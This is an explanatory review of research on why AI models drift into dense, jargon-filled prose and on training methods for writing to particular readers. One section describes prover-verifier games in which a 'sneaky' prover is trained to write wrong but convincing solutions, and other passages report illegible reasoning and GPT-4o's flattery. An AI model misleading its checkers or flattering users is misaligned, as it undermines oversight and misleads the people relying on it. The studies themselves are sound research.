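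Demonstration fine-tuning does limit how far a model can drift, according to the second theorem. If a text is common among the example answers, a model that stops writing it incurs a growing penalty. The limit may be high, though, and according to the paper, a particular model could drift further under fine-tuning than another does under verifiable rewards.

These theorems describe what training can do, which may be far from what it usually does. They also leave out the KL penalty. When the reward is between 0 and 1, that penalty keeps the ideal trained model from lowering the probability of any text by more than a factor of exp(1/β), so the drift stays finite.

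The third theorem is the source of the paper's most striking claim, that developers can't limit drift without limiting reward. For any limit on drift, it proves, some looser limit allows a higher average reward. This sounds as if clear writing must cost accuracy, but the definition of drift includes wrong answers. Suppose people asked for 7 × 8 say 56 in 95% of cases and 54 in the other 5%, and a model uses exactly the same wording but makes fewer mistakes:

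| How often the model says 54 | Drift |
|---|---|
| 5%, the same as people | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 |
| One time in a million | 0.49 |
| Never | Infinite |

The model's language is equally clear in every row. Its drift rises only because it stops making a mistake that people make. By this definition, a model that always gave the same lucid explanation would have infinite drift, because it would never write the other things people might.

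Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. But they argue that if a problem is so hard that people mostly get it wrong, and a model kept to typical human reasoning but reached the right answer, the words in its reasoning would have to mean something new. The model could instead write the clear, correct reasoning that a few people would produce, and write it more often than they do. The paper's assumptions give every text, including a clear and correct solution, some chance of coming from a person. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model must write obscurely to be right.

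None of the paper's experiments tests this claim, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that switched between English and Chinese. A penalty for switching made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that stopped reasoning in the intended language when it was rewarded only for accuracy. An extra reward for staying in that language fixed the problem without reducing accuracy. Both cases concern which language a model uses, so neither shows how making dense English plainer would affect performance.

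#### Following another model's reasoning

Sullivan and Koller compared verifiable-reward training with demonstration fine-tuning by training three base models on school maths problems, running each method five times per model. To measure how easy the reasoning was to follow, they cut it off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other language models then tried to guess which answer it was leading to, without seeing the question.

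| Model | Right before training | Right after verifiable rewards | Right after demonstrations | Difference in how well readers followed the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

The last column compares versions with similar accuracy and adds up the differences across the cut-off points. A negative number means the readers followed the reasoning less well after verifiable-reward training. This happened with Llama and Gemma, which had to learn to solve the problems. Qwen could already solve many of them, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after the answer. The researchers conclude that drift is a side effect of learning something new.

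They also used the other runs of the same model as readers. Copies of Llama and Gemma trained with verifiable rewards followed one another's reasoning less well than copies trained on demonstrations did, which suggests that each run had developed its own way of writing. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that, without any penalty, the random seed decided which form a model preferred. But the readers' training differed too, so differences in reading ability may explain some of the gap.

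Three models are too few to separate the novelty of a task from other differences between Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The models are also very small, all the problems came from one collection, and the readers were language models. Chatbot users normally read the final answer, not the reasoning. The study reasonably supports the warning that rewarding correctness alone doesn't keep reasoning readable, but it provides little evidence about how much of the difficulty users encounter.

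### Where coined terms come from

Users complained about such language throughout the summer of 2026. *How to stop Claude from saying load-bearing* (joladev, 2026), a parody post from July, offers a script that replaces "load-bearing" with "cooked" and "seam" with "whatchamacallit" before the text reaches the screen. *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* (cmart, 2026), from August, complains of "short punchy sentences" and points out that Anthropic's own essays are easy to read. Other people built a translator between English and "Claudish", a nickname for Claude's style.

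Posts like these show which phrases annoy people who write about chatbots, but not how common the phrases are or how many readers they confuse. The posts also mix complaints about repetition with complaints about unclear terms. Most people can work out that a "load-bearing" assumption is one that the rest depends on, so the complaint about that term is probably about repetition. "Seam" is harder to understand. Programmers use it for a place where they can change how software behaves without editing the code there, and a reader who doesn't know that may take it to mean any join or gap.

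Sullivan and Koller illustrate Claudish with "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge". The Claudish version has seven words and the plain one has four, so a wish to save words can't explain the longer wording. The example is weak evidence about Claude because it comes from the translator, whose output ProgramAsWeights' *English ↔ Claudish* describes as deliberately over-engineered.

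#### Reasoning that leaks into answers

One explanation is that models develop a private language in their reasoning and then use it in their answers. The reasoning can be hard to read. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 found its reasoning text "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Sullivan and Koller reproduce lines from GPT-5's reasoning such as "Ear illusions." and "But forging above". They also cite Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages considerably reduced performance, so the passages apparently helped the models.

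Leakage from a model's reasoning into its answers is plausible because the same network writes both, and because a habit spread to related constructions in the length-penalty experiment. But the habit barely spread to unrelated constructions, and none of this evidence shows a term passing from a model's reasoning into its answer.

#### Labels from long tasks

A more ordinary explanation is that a model coins terms as it works, then uses them in answers to readers who have never seen them. Suppose an agent spends an hour on a slow database and starts calling the work of following index entries back to their rows the "pointer tax". The label is useful in its notes, but by the time the agent writes its final report, the term has appeared twenty times in the preceding text. A model that predicts the next token from that text is likely to use the term again, even though the database's owner has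 not seen it before.

People do this too, but a colleague who wasn't there can interrupt and ask. A checker that only runs the code never does.

Clark and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They quote a coding report in which Opus 5 wrote "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original", and note that the unusual wording appeared four times in that conversation. Programmers call a failing test red, so the sentence means that each new test failed on the old code, as it should. They also found that the features that make prose difficult were generally less pronounced in single-reply essays than in chats and coding sessions, and speculate that long exchanges demand more compression. However, essays differ from coding reports in many other ways, and the models overused rare word sequences in essays too. The study also counted rare word sequences, which may consist of familiar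 words, rather than undefined labels.

#### Expert examples and reward models

Some terms may come from example answers written by experts. Models readily copy the register of the examples they are trained on, and a specialist may not notice that a word needs explaining. This would explain real technical terms such as "seam" or "fixture", but not labels that no specialist uses. Companies rarely publish who wrote their examples, so there is no direct evidence that expert writing caused the recent complaints.

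Reward models are the best-measured of the possible causes. In the controlled pairs described earlier, their scores reflected little of people's dislike of jargon. That may better explain why a term survives training than why a model invented it. The tests also used established terms, and a reward model might score made-up ones differently. On his blog, cmart considers whether millions of human preferences produced Claude's style. He doubts it because, he argues, centuries of competition for readers never pushed human writing in that direction. He offers no data for this argument, and he assumes that raters judge a chatbot's answer the way readers choose a book.

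All four causes could operate at once, and each fits some terms better than others. A label that occurs in one project and nowhere else probably comes from the task. One that appears in thousands of unrelated conversations must come from training. A developer could separate them with these checks:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that leaks | Search the reasoning for undefined terms from the answers, on short tasks as well as long ones | The terms appear in the reasoning first, even on short tasks |
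| Labels from long tasks | Have the model report on the same finished work with and without its earlier notes | Undefined labels mostly disappear without the notes |
| Expert-written examples | Search the example answers for the terms, then train a small model on a version that explains them | The terms are common in the examples, and the new model explains them |
| Reward models that accept jargon | Score pairs of answers that differ only in the term | The version with the undefined term scores as well or better |

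The second check takes the least effort, and it is the only one an outsider can run on a commercial chatbot, because the others require access to the model's full reasoning, its training data or its reward model. If the check succeeds, the developer could have the agent write its report in a fresh conversation, from a list of facts that doesn't include the labels.

### What developers say they changed

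A model's own phrases come from training, so changing them usually means changing the model. The menu text in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is different because a person writes it and can edit it. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes how a stock phrase in Claude Code appears in a bug report, then on a website that tracks it and on a mug, and then disappears in the next model. In July 2025, the tool asked a user whether it should delete some code. The user typed "Yes please", and it replied "You're absolutely right!"

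Anthropic advertised clearer writing when it replaced Opus 5 in September 2026. According to the product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, the new model "leads with what matters, avoids jargon, and follows your writing rules" and explains code changes in plain language. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), published six days later, makes the same general claim for the smaller model. The Opus 5.5 page doesn't say what Anthropic changed in training, so we can't tell from the improvement which explanation of the earlier style was right.

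Oberoi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* that Anthropic acknowledged users' concerns about how Opus 5 communicated. Early testers praised its successor, Opus 5.5. An engineer at the finance company Ramp wrote that "verbose, hard-to-follow output" had been their biggest frustration with frontier models and that Opus 5.5 fixed it. As this complaint illustrates, an answer can be both padded and dense. But Anthropic selected the testimonials, and they don't measure how well readers understood the answers. The list of gains that opens Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 includes coding, computer use, mathematics, science and long professional tasks, but not clearer writing.

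The independent counts described earlier support the claim for Opus 5.5. In eight of Clark and colleagues' 21 comparisons, Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 and the 95% intervals didn't overlap, so those differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But Franzen reports that Graphite identified 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did in comparable articles. Clark and colleagues tested Sonnet 5 but not Sonnet 5.5, so their counts can't confirm the claim for the smaller model.

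Opus 5.5 also weakens the case that better results require stranger language. Anthropic describes it as a major step up from Opus 5 in performance, and Clark and colleagues found that its replies contain fewer of the features that make prose hard to read. Their counts cover only the replies, so its reasoning may still be dense. But users need only the reply to be clear, and developers can reward that separately.

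## Training a model to write for a particular reader

A programmer who has never studied databases might ask a chatbot why an index speeds up a search, and so might an engineer choosing between two kinds of index. They need different answers, but the question alone doesn't show which of them is asking.

When raters disagree, ordinary preference training favours the majority. Suppose 70% of raters are beginners, who choose the plain answer 90% of the time, and 30% are engineers, who choose the jargon answer 90% of the time. The plain answer wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, of comparisons. If the records don't describe the raters, the reward model learns to score the plain answer about 0.66 higher for every reader. If the model was equally likely to write either answer before training and β is 0.05, the ideal trained model would write the plain answer more than 500,000 times as often as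 the jargon answer, so practically every engineer would get the beginner's explanation. If each record described the rater, the reward model could learn a separate preference for each group.

### Four kinds of audience-oriented data

Audience-oriented data consists of training examples written for, or labelled with, a particular kind of reader. These invented records show four common kinds. (The elementary-school answer contains a mistake that comes up later.)

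| Kind of data | What the model gets | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered for laypeople | Why do databases find things faster with an index? | It's like the letter tabs in an address book. You jump to the right letter instead of reading every page. |
| Expert and plain-language pairs | A selective predicate lets the planner replace a sequential scan with an index lookup. | If only a few rows match your search, the database can use the index to find them without reading the whole table. |
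| One explanation at several school levels | Why is the sky blue? | Elementary school: Air scatters blue light the most. High school: Air molecules scatter short wavelengths, such as blue, more than long ones, such as red. Graduate school: Rayleigh scattering varies as 1/λ⁴. |
| Examples labelled with a reader | Reader: writes simple programs, has never studied databases. Question: Why does an index speed up a search? | An index is a sorted copy of one column, with the row number beside each value. |

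ELI5, a dataset from 2019, takes its questions and answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations. Such exchanges are plentiful because volunteers have already written them. But they rarely include what the person asking already knew, so a model trained on them can learn only one general way of writing for lay readers.

Publishers such as Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, publish both a technical abstract and a plain-language summary of the same work. A developer can train a model on these pairs to turn abstracts into plain-language summaries. The model learns from the pairs what to explain and what to leave out, so if the summaries are careless, it learns to leave out information that readers need.

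For *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) prompted models, including GPT-4, to write explanations at three school levels. For 40 questions, two of the researchers also searched for existing explanations, using the ELI5 forum for elementary school, blogs and general web pages for high school, and research papers for graduate school. They built the collection to test models, but a developer could use the same format for training.

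A developer makes labelled examples by putting a description of the reader before the question. Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) stored their data this way in *Know Your Audience*, linking each question and target reader to several answers. The training data should include the same question with different readers. If all the beginners ask about indexes and all the engineers ask about query planners, the model can learn to match its register to the topic instead of the description.

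### How well models adapt to a stated reader

If a teacher model writes the labelled examples but doesn't adapt them to the intended reader, the labels will mean very little. Rooein and colleagues tested four early models, including ChatGPT, on 100 science questions. They named the reader's age or education, or asked for a certain difficulty. They then scored the answers for Flesch reading ease, where a higher score means easier text. The recommended range for a fifth-grader is 90 to 100, but ChatGPT's answers averaged 17.6 for fifth-graders and 17.2 for college graduates. Across the four models, only about 15% of answers fell in the recommended range for their intended reader.

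The formula did not capture all of the adaptation. A classifier that Rooein and colleagues trained on the answers could distinguish those for children from those for adults with a score of 0.95 out of 1. It could not distinguish narrower age groups or school levels, so the models evidently used only two styles, one for children and one for everyone else.

Joshi and colleagues asked people instead of relying on a formula. In their first study, participants acted as teachers and judged which school level an explanation suited, without knowing the intended one. GPT-4 wrote three explanations for each of 400 questions, and three people judged each explanation. The majority verdict matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It matched 79% of the time for explanations the researchers had found on the web. That comparison covers only 40 questions, and it shows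 what a careful search can find, because the researchers had picked each text to fit its level.

Participants thought most of GPT-4's explanations suited high school. The measurements suggest why:

| GPT-4's explanations | Elementary school | High school | Graduate school | No level given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% | 50% |
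| Flesch reading ease | 54 | 46 | 35 | 41 |

Each measure moves in the right direction, but not far enough. On Rooein and colleagues' scale, a score of 54 suits grades 10 to 12, and both 46 and 35 suit college students. When the prompt gave no level, GPT-4 used about as many uncommon words as it did for high school, so by default it wrote for roughly a high-school graduate.

In the second study, adults with different levels of education read explanations as learners. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a new concept and connected it to something the reader already knew. Of the GPT-4 explanations, the researchers used only those that the first group had matched to the right level. Even so, participants with graduate degrees in physics found an informative explanation at their own level for just 19% of questions. Joshi and colleagues had removed specialist questions from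 the collection, so a physicist may have had little to learn. But web explanations did better with every group, so the choice of questions can't fully explain the shortfall.

Newer models adapt more, though still unevenly. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026), models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. Sonnet 4.5 did best on jargon, measured as the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones. Its jargon increased at all four steps between levels for 46% of the questions, compared with the 6% expected if each step were a coin flip. Most failures were at the upper levels. Between postdoctoral and senior researcher, Sonnet's jargon increased for only 55% of questions, close to chance. Failures there matter less than at lower levels, because those two readers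 know many of the same terms.

Length changed much more reliably than jargon. DeepSeek-V3.1 made its answers longer at every step up in expertise for 99% of the questions, while even Sonnet 4.5 increased the number of separate facts at every step for only 33%. The models seem to treat expertise partly as a request for more text. The results were similar with 459 questions, and with levels that ran from a child to an expert.

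Readers may not notice the adaptation. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) reports a construction case study in which participants tried to identify the intended reader of explanations of task plans. The adaptation was least visible in the explanations for non-experts, who needed it most. Participants recognised 36.7% of these, compared with 44.0% of those for AI experts and 55.0% of those for domain experts, where guessing would give 33.3%.

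### Guessing what the reader knows

Most users never describe themselves, so the model has to estimate their knowledge from what they write. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found such an estimate inside three small open models. They compared sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences typical of novices, and calculated a direction for expertise, as Fein and colleagues did for padding.

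Fuentes and Mueller raised the reading level of a model's answers by pushing it in this direction as it answered, and lowered the level by pushing it the other way. The estimate also rose when a user mentioned a relevant profession. The models therefore have some of what they need to adapt to a reader, and training could make better use of it. But the researchers measured reading level with formulas, so the experiment doesn't show that the harder answers suited experts.

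A developer can also have a language model label the user's expertise from the text of a conversation. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses a prompt with five levels, from novice to expert, and defines an expert partly as someone who can use specialised terms. *RecQuest* (2025) compares three methods. One judges the whole conversation at once, another first lists the specialist phrases the user introduced, and the third updates its estimate after each message. *ExPerT* (2026) combines the wording of a question with the user's keystrokes.

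Specialist words are weak evidence of understanding. Suppose that of every 100 people who ask about database indexes, 80 are beginners and 20 are engineers, and that "B-tree" appears in 10% of the beginners' questions and 60% of the engineers'. Eight beginners and 12 engineers will use the word. A model that treats it as proof of expertise will give eight of those 20 people an answer they can't follow. Those beginners may have copied the word from an error message, or they may be asking because they don't understand it.

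To keep its estimate of the reader's knowledge stable, *RecQuest* uses an update rule that lets the estimate rise but never fall. This could make an overestimate permanent. If a user asks "What's a B-tree?" late in a long conversation, that question should count for more than an earlier message that used the term.

*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) proposes asking the user instead. The extra message is worthwhile before a long explanation but annoying before a one-line answer. Another option is to let readers adjust the level themselves. Panigrahi and August gave 16 people, most of them with research backgrounds, a slider that made answers about unfamiliar science simpler or more complex. Thirteen liked the flexibility, and 13 found that an ordinary chatbot sometimes got the amount of information or jargon wrong. But 10 wanted bigger differences between the levels, so a slider still depends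 on a model that can write for each kind of reader.

### A weaker model as the reader

A reward can include a reader directly if it depends on what somebody can do with the text. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and the smaller one typically had about a thousandth of the larger one's pretraining compute. The large model is the prover and the small one is the verifier. The training used school maths problems with known answers and went in rounds:

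1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some of them wrong.
2. The researchers train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. They train the prover by reinforcement learning in two roles. As the "helpful" prover it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover it should write wrong ones that do.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their original weights, and start the next round.

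The sneaky role produces wrong answers containing tricks that raise the verifier's scores. The verifier learns from these examples to ignore the tricks, which the prover could otherwise use to earn rewards.

The reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution lies above or below the average for the same problem and role. With a few invented scores, it works like this:

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to average | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
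|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but convincing | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

Any solution that doesn't score above the average gets −1, so the helpful prover loses a point for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow. A reward for correctness alone would give that solution full marks.

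In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could follow the solutions too, giving contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. They also trained a prover on correctness alone. Its solutions grew longer, as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People made nearly twice as many errors when checking these heavily optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

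After the helpful prover was trained with the verifier, people could check its solutions about as well as the starting model's, and it solved more problems. But it improved only half as much as a model trained on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% with the verifier and 80% without it.

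A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but people found them hard to check. An artificial reader should therefore be weaker than the writer but still able to judge the writer's work.

A small language model is also an odd substitute for a beginner. Its training data probably includes thousands of pages that mention B-trees, but it may lose track of a long argument, so using it as the reader rewards small steps more than definitions. One of OpenAI's examples is a question about the age of a girl's father. The starting model answered it in two sentences. After five rounds of training, the model used nine, repeating a fact from the question and giving the father's age twice. The extra sentences make an error easier to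 spot, but some readers would consider them padding.

The experiment used one set of maths problems and measured whether people could detect errors, not whether they learned anything. The method needs known answers, so a developer can't apply it directly to questions of taste. It also trains a sneaky prover alongside the helpful one. In a pilot study that the researchers describe as possibly flawed, people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as the rounds went on.

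Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They first trained a solver on correctness alone, then trained a second model, the translator, to turn the solutions into a form that a verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, even if it was wrong. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single prover trained by a method similar to that of Kirchner and colleagues got 22.3% right, though it may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.

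This arrangement would suit a chatbot, because the reasoning can stay dense while a separate step translates it for the reader. But Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test the translations on people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, which is promising but doesn't show that anyone found them easier to understand.

### Spreading information evenly

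Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, used a theory of reading instead of a reader. In this theory, the information in a word is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. People take longer to read surprising words, and the theory holds that they prefer text in which surprisal stays fairly even. The phrase "So grounded in early perceptual processing" would put several high-surprisal words close together. Spreading them out would give the reader time to absorb each one.

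Li and Xu first tried to reward evenness throughout an answer, but this failed on their main model, Llama 3 8B. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, fell from 45.8% to 21.0%. Good explanations don't have constant density, since a greeting carries little information and a definition carries a lot. The researchers therefore changed the reward to favour a wide range over the whole answer but smooth changes from one token to the next:

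reward = β × (0.25 × spread − 0.75 × jumpiness)

Here β only sets the scale of the reward. Spread is the standard deviation of surprisal. Jumpiness looks at each run of three tokens, adds the surprisals of the outer two, subtracts twice the middle one, and averages the sizes of the results. With β at 1, three short sequences would score as follows:

| Surprisal of five tokens | Spread | Jumpiness | Reward |
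|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 6, 2, 6, 2 | 1.96 | 8 | −5.51 |

The sequence that climbs steadily gets the highest reward, and the sequence that alternates between easy and hard tokens gets much less. Training uses ordinary preference pairs and raises this reward for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

The new method performed about as well as SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses an answer's average probability per token as its reward. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the new method won 63.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 62.7% on Arena-Hard, while SimPO won 60.8% and 66.6%. Language models did all the judging, and an earlier reward model had chosen the preferred answers in the training data.

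Li and Xu also examined the optional "that", which the length penalty of Clark and colleagues had almost eliminated. Using sentences from recorded phone calls, they counted the word as necessary where it made surprisal change more smoothly. Their model correctly favoured "that" in 78% of necessary cases, barely more than SimPO (77%) and somewhat more than the original model (73%). The raw counts differ more, at 676, 617 and 495, because each model's own probabilities determine how many cases count as necessary. Where the word was redundant, all three models still favoured it about 91% of the time.

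A deeper problem is that surprisal is based on the model's predictions, not the reader's. After "index" and "table", the word "heap" may be quite predictable to a language model even though a beginner has no idea what it means. Rewarding smoothness could therefore train the model to spread out the information in a sentence without explaining any of the terms. A developer writing for a particular reader would need to estimate surprisal with a model of what that reader knows, which raises the same difficulty again.

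### Stereotyped readers

Training data built without asking real readers what they want will reflect assumptions about them. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to predict which answers 50 famous people would prefer. The preferred and rejected answers were about equally long overall, but in the group of AI professors the preferred answers were much more often the longer ones. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's choices reflect an assumption that professors want every available detail, and they found the word "expert" unusually often in its reasons for these choices.

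No professor made any of those choices. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 78% of a sample, but the sample covered only politicians and celebrities known for their diets. *Clarify User Expertise* assumes the opposite about experts, that they expect dense answers that begin with the conclusion and omit the background. A model trained on this assumption would write experts short answers instead of the long ones that the first assumption would produce. The developer could ask some experts which they prefer.

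Irrelevant personal details can also change the answer. Fuentes and Mueller added a phrase such as "I'm a woman" or a statement about income to questions from 20 occupations. Stated income affected the reading level of the answers in the models they tested, although income is not evidence of what a person knows. Stated race and gender mostly changed the models' internal estimate of the user's expertise, without a visible effect on reading level. Differences in reading level generally shrank when the user also gave an occupation. A reader description should therefore state what the person knows about the topic and leave out details that could lead the model to guess.

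A model told that a reader has little schooling can also write as if the reader were a child. An adult who left school early may need a term explained, but doesn't need to be addressed that way. Joshi and colleagues were studying adults, but when they asked GPT-4 to write for people with an elementary-school education, it often added phrases such as "playing in the park" or "other kids". They had to tell it to leave out ornamental wording.

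The topic of a question may trigger the same condescension. Participants judged some of GPT-4's explanations for high-school or graduate readers to be suitable for elementary school. The questions that led to these explanations were more similar to ELI5 forum questions than the rest were. Joshi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 associates such questions with simple answers, regardless of who asks. They couldn't inspect its training data, so they have only a correlation. If they are right, adding more ELI5 answers to training data could make a model talk down to any expert who asks an everyday question.

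### Errors that simplification introduces

According to the elementary-school answer in the table of training records, air scatters blue light the most, but it scatters violet light more. The sky looks blue partly because sunlight contains less violet and our eyes are less sensitive to it. "Air scatters blue light more than red" is true and just as easy to read. A child wouldn't notice the difference between the two claims, and a readability formula wouldn't detect it.

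Omissions can do as much harm. Shortening the plain answer about indexes to "An index makes searches faster" makes it false for a search that matches most of the table. An explanation can also become so simple that it no longer answers the question. One example from Joshi and colleagues tries to explain why the sky is blue by describing sunlight hitting "little bits of air" and getting scattered, without mentioning colour.

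Tests of adaptation mostly measure how hard the text is or whether it seems to suit the reader, so a simple falsehood can score well. Kim and Lee did check whether the translator kept the solver's answer, and it did 99.8% of the time on test problems. But this check covers only the final answer, so it would miss errors in an explanation of why the sky is blue, which consists entirely of intermediate claims.

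A developer can check a simplified explanation by having an expert list the claims in the full version and mark each as kept, omitted or changed. Omitting a claim is acceptable if the rest remains true and the reader doesn't need the missing part, while any changed claim must be one the expert would still defend. The developer should then ask people from the intended audience questions about the simple version, since a correct sentence can still leave them with a false belief.

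### The default reader

None of these studies shows that training on audience-oriented data changes a frontier model's default register, meaning the way it writes when nobody has described the reader. Rooein and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues, and Panigrahi and August prompted models that were already trained. Kim and Lee trained small models, as did Li and Xu. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model that was large for its time, but only on school maths.

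In the most relevant study, Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preference pairs, each preceded by a description of the person. GPT-4 then judged whether the model's answers suited people who weren't in the training data. With a description, the model won 63% of its comparisons on average. Without one, it won 47%, compared with 48% for a model given ordinary preference training. The model had learned to use descriptions, but its default answers were no better. The pairs differed mainly in content, such as whether a recipe was vegan, so training on pairs that differ in register might give different results.

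A possible remedy is to remove the description of the reader from some of the training records. If the developer wants the default answer to suit a curious beginner, the description should be removed only from records with answers written for beginners. To test this, the developer could train one copy of a model with these records and another without them, ask both the same questions with no description, and give the answers to beginners and engineers. The beginners should understand more of the first copy's answers. The engineers' results would show how much less useful the new default is to them. The developer could also check whether engineers can get the technical answer back by adding a one-line description of themselves.

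## Steering register with instructions

A one-line description of the reader changes an answer without changing the model's weights. The line becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it changes which answers are most probable. To train models to follow such instructions, developers put constraints such as a word limit or a named reader into some training prompts, then demonstrate or reward answers that obey them.

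A simple calculation shows why this can work well and why it sometimes fails. Suppose the model has to choose between a plain register and a padded one:

new odds of plain over padded = old odds × (how common the instruction was before plain answers / how common it was before padded ones)

Suppose a model normally writes three padded answers for every plain one, and that in training "use under 100 words" was ten times as common before plain answers as before padded ones. The instruction then raises the odds of a plain answer from 1:3 to 10:3, so the model writes plainly 77% of the time. If it had normally written one plain answer in a thousand, the same instruction would raise the share to only about 1%. A real model doesn't pick a register in a single step, but the calculation explains why an instruction can easily bring out a register the model often uses but may fail to produce one that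 was rare in training.

### Whose instruction wins

A chatbot often receives several instructions about style at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by the instructions of an operator who builds a product on the model, and then the user's requests. Guidelines come last, and even the context can override them. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one.

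If an operator's system prompt limits answers to 80 words, a user who asks for every detail should still get a short answer. Without that limit, the user should get the detail, because most of OpenAI's rules about length and clarity are only guidelines.

#### What the developers ask for

OpenAI tells the model to express doubt when the doubt would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Because a hedge makes a right answer worse but a wrong answer better, how sure the model should be before it drops the hedge depends on the stakes. Suppose a hedge loses 1 point when the answer is right and gains 4 when it is wrong. Hedging is then worthwhile for answers less than 80% likely to be right. If the gain is 19 points, the threshold rises to 95%.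 OpenAI gives no such numbers, but it asks for more explicit doubt when the stakes are high.

OpenAI also tells the model to avoid stock hedges like "there's no one-size-fits-all solution", disclaimers, repeated apologies and reminders that it is an AI. It asks for thorough answers and finished work, but no redundant text, which wastes the reader's time and the operator's money. Its example of directness is a question about the capital of France. The good answer names Paris at once, while the bad one starts with France's location, history and culture.

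Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on explaining the reasons for good behaviour. Anthropic counts needless caveats and uninvited moralising as failures of over-caution, and it wants Claude to be tactful without misleading anyone. OpenAI's paired good and bad answers are easier to turn into tests. Reasons may be more useful in cases that no example covers, though a model could apply them in ways its developer didn't intend.

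Both documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests to measure how well models follow it. OpenAI also keeps revising the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how to handle questions with false premises, which InstructGPT handled poorly in its answer about eating socks.

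#### System prompts and settings

A system prompt lets a company change a chatbot's tone quickly, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became too flattering. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a system prompt update to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone. Anthropic also uses system prompts for tone, and Willison quotes a passage from Claude Fable 5.1's prompt that instructs the model to take responsibility for mistakes without "excessive apology" when a user is rude.

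OpenAI has also released new versions of its models to fix their style. In March 2026 it said that GPT-5.3 Instant added fewer unnecessary caveats, and about two weeks later it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…". A May update to GPT-5.5 Instant made overly long or bullet-heavy answers less common. OpenAI's notes give no figures for these improvements.

Users can also adjust register somewhat through product settings, without writing instructions. ChatGPT has a menu for the basic style and tone, with adjustments for warmth and emoji. Claude's "effort" setting mainly controls how much the model thinks, but it can affect the prose too. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that at higher effort the model may explain causes at length and survey options it won't pursue.

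A limit on output tokens is a poor way to get a short answer because it can cut the text off in the middle. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, the model's thinking also counts towards the limit, so a lot of thinking can leave too little room for the reply.

### Writing the instruction

A good instruction identifies the reader and what they know, states how they will use the answer, includes a sample and sets a length. The writer then tests it. For a quick check, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague would be confused, the model probably will be too.

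Take the question about database indexes. The sample should cover a different subject, so that the model can copy its manner without copying its facts. This one is about a web cache:

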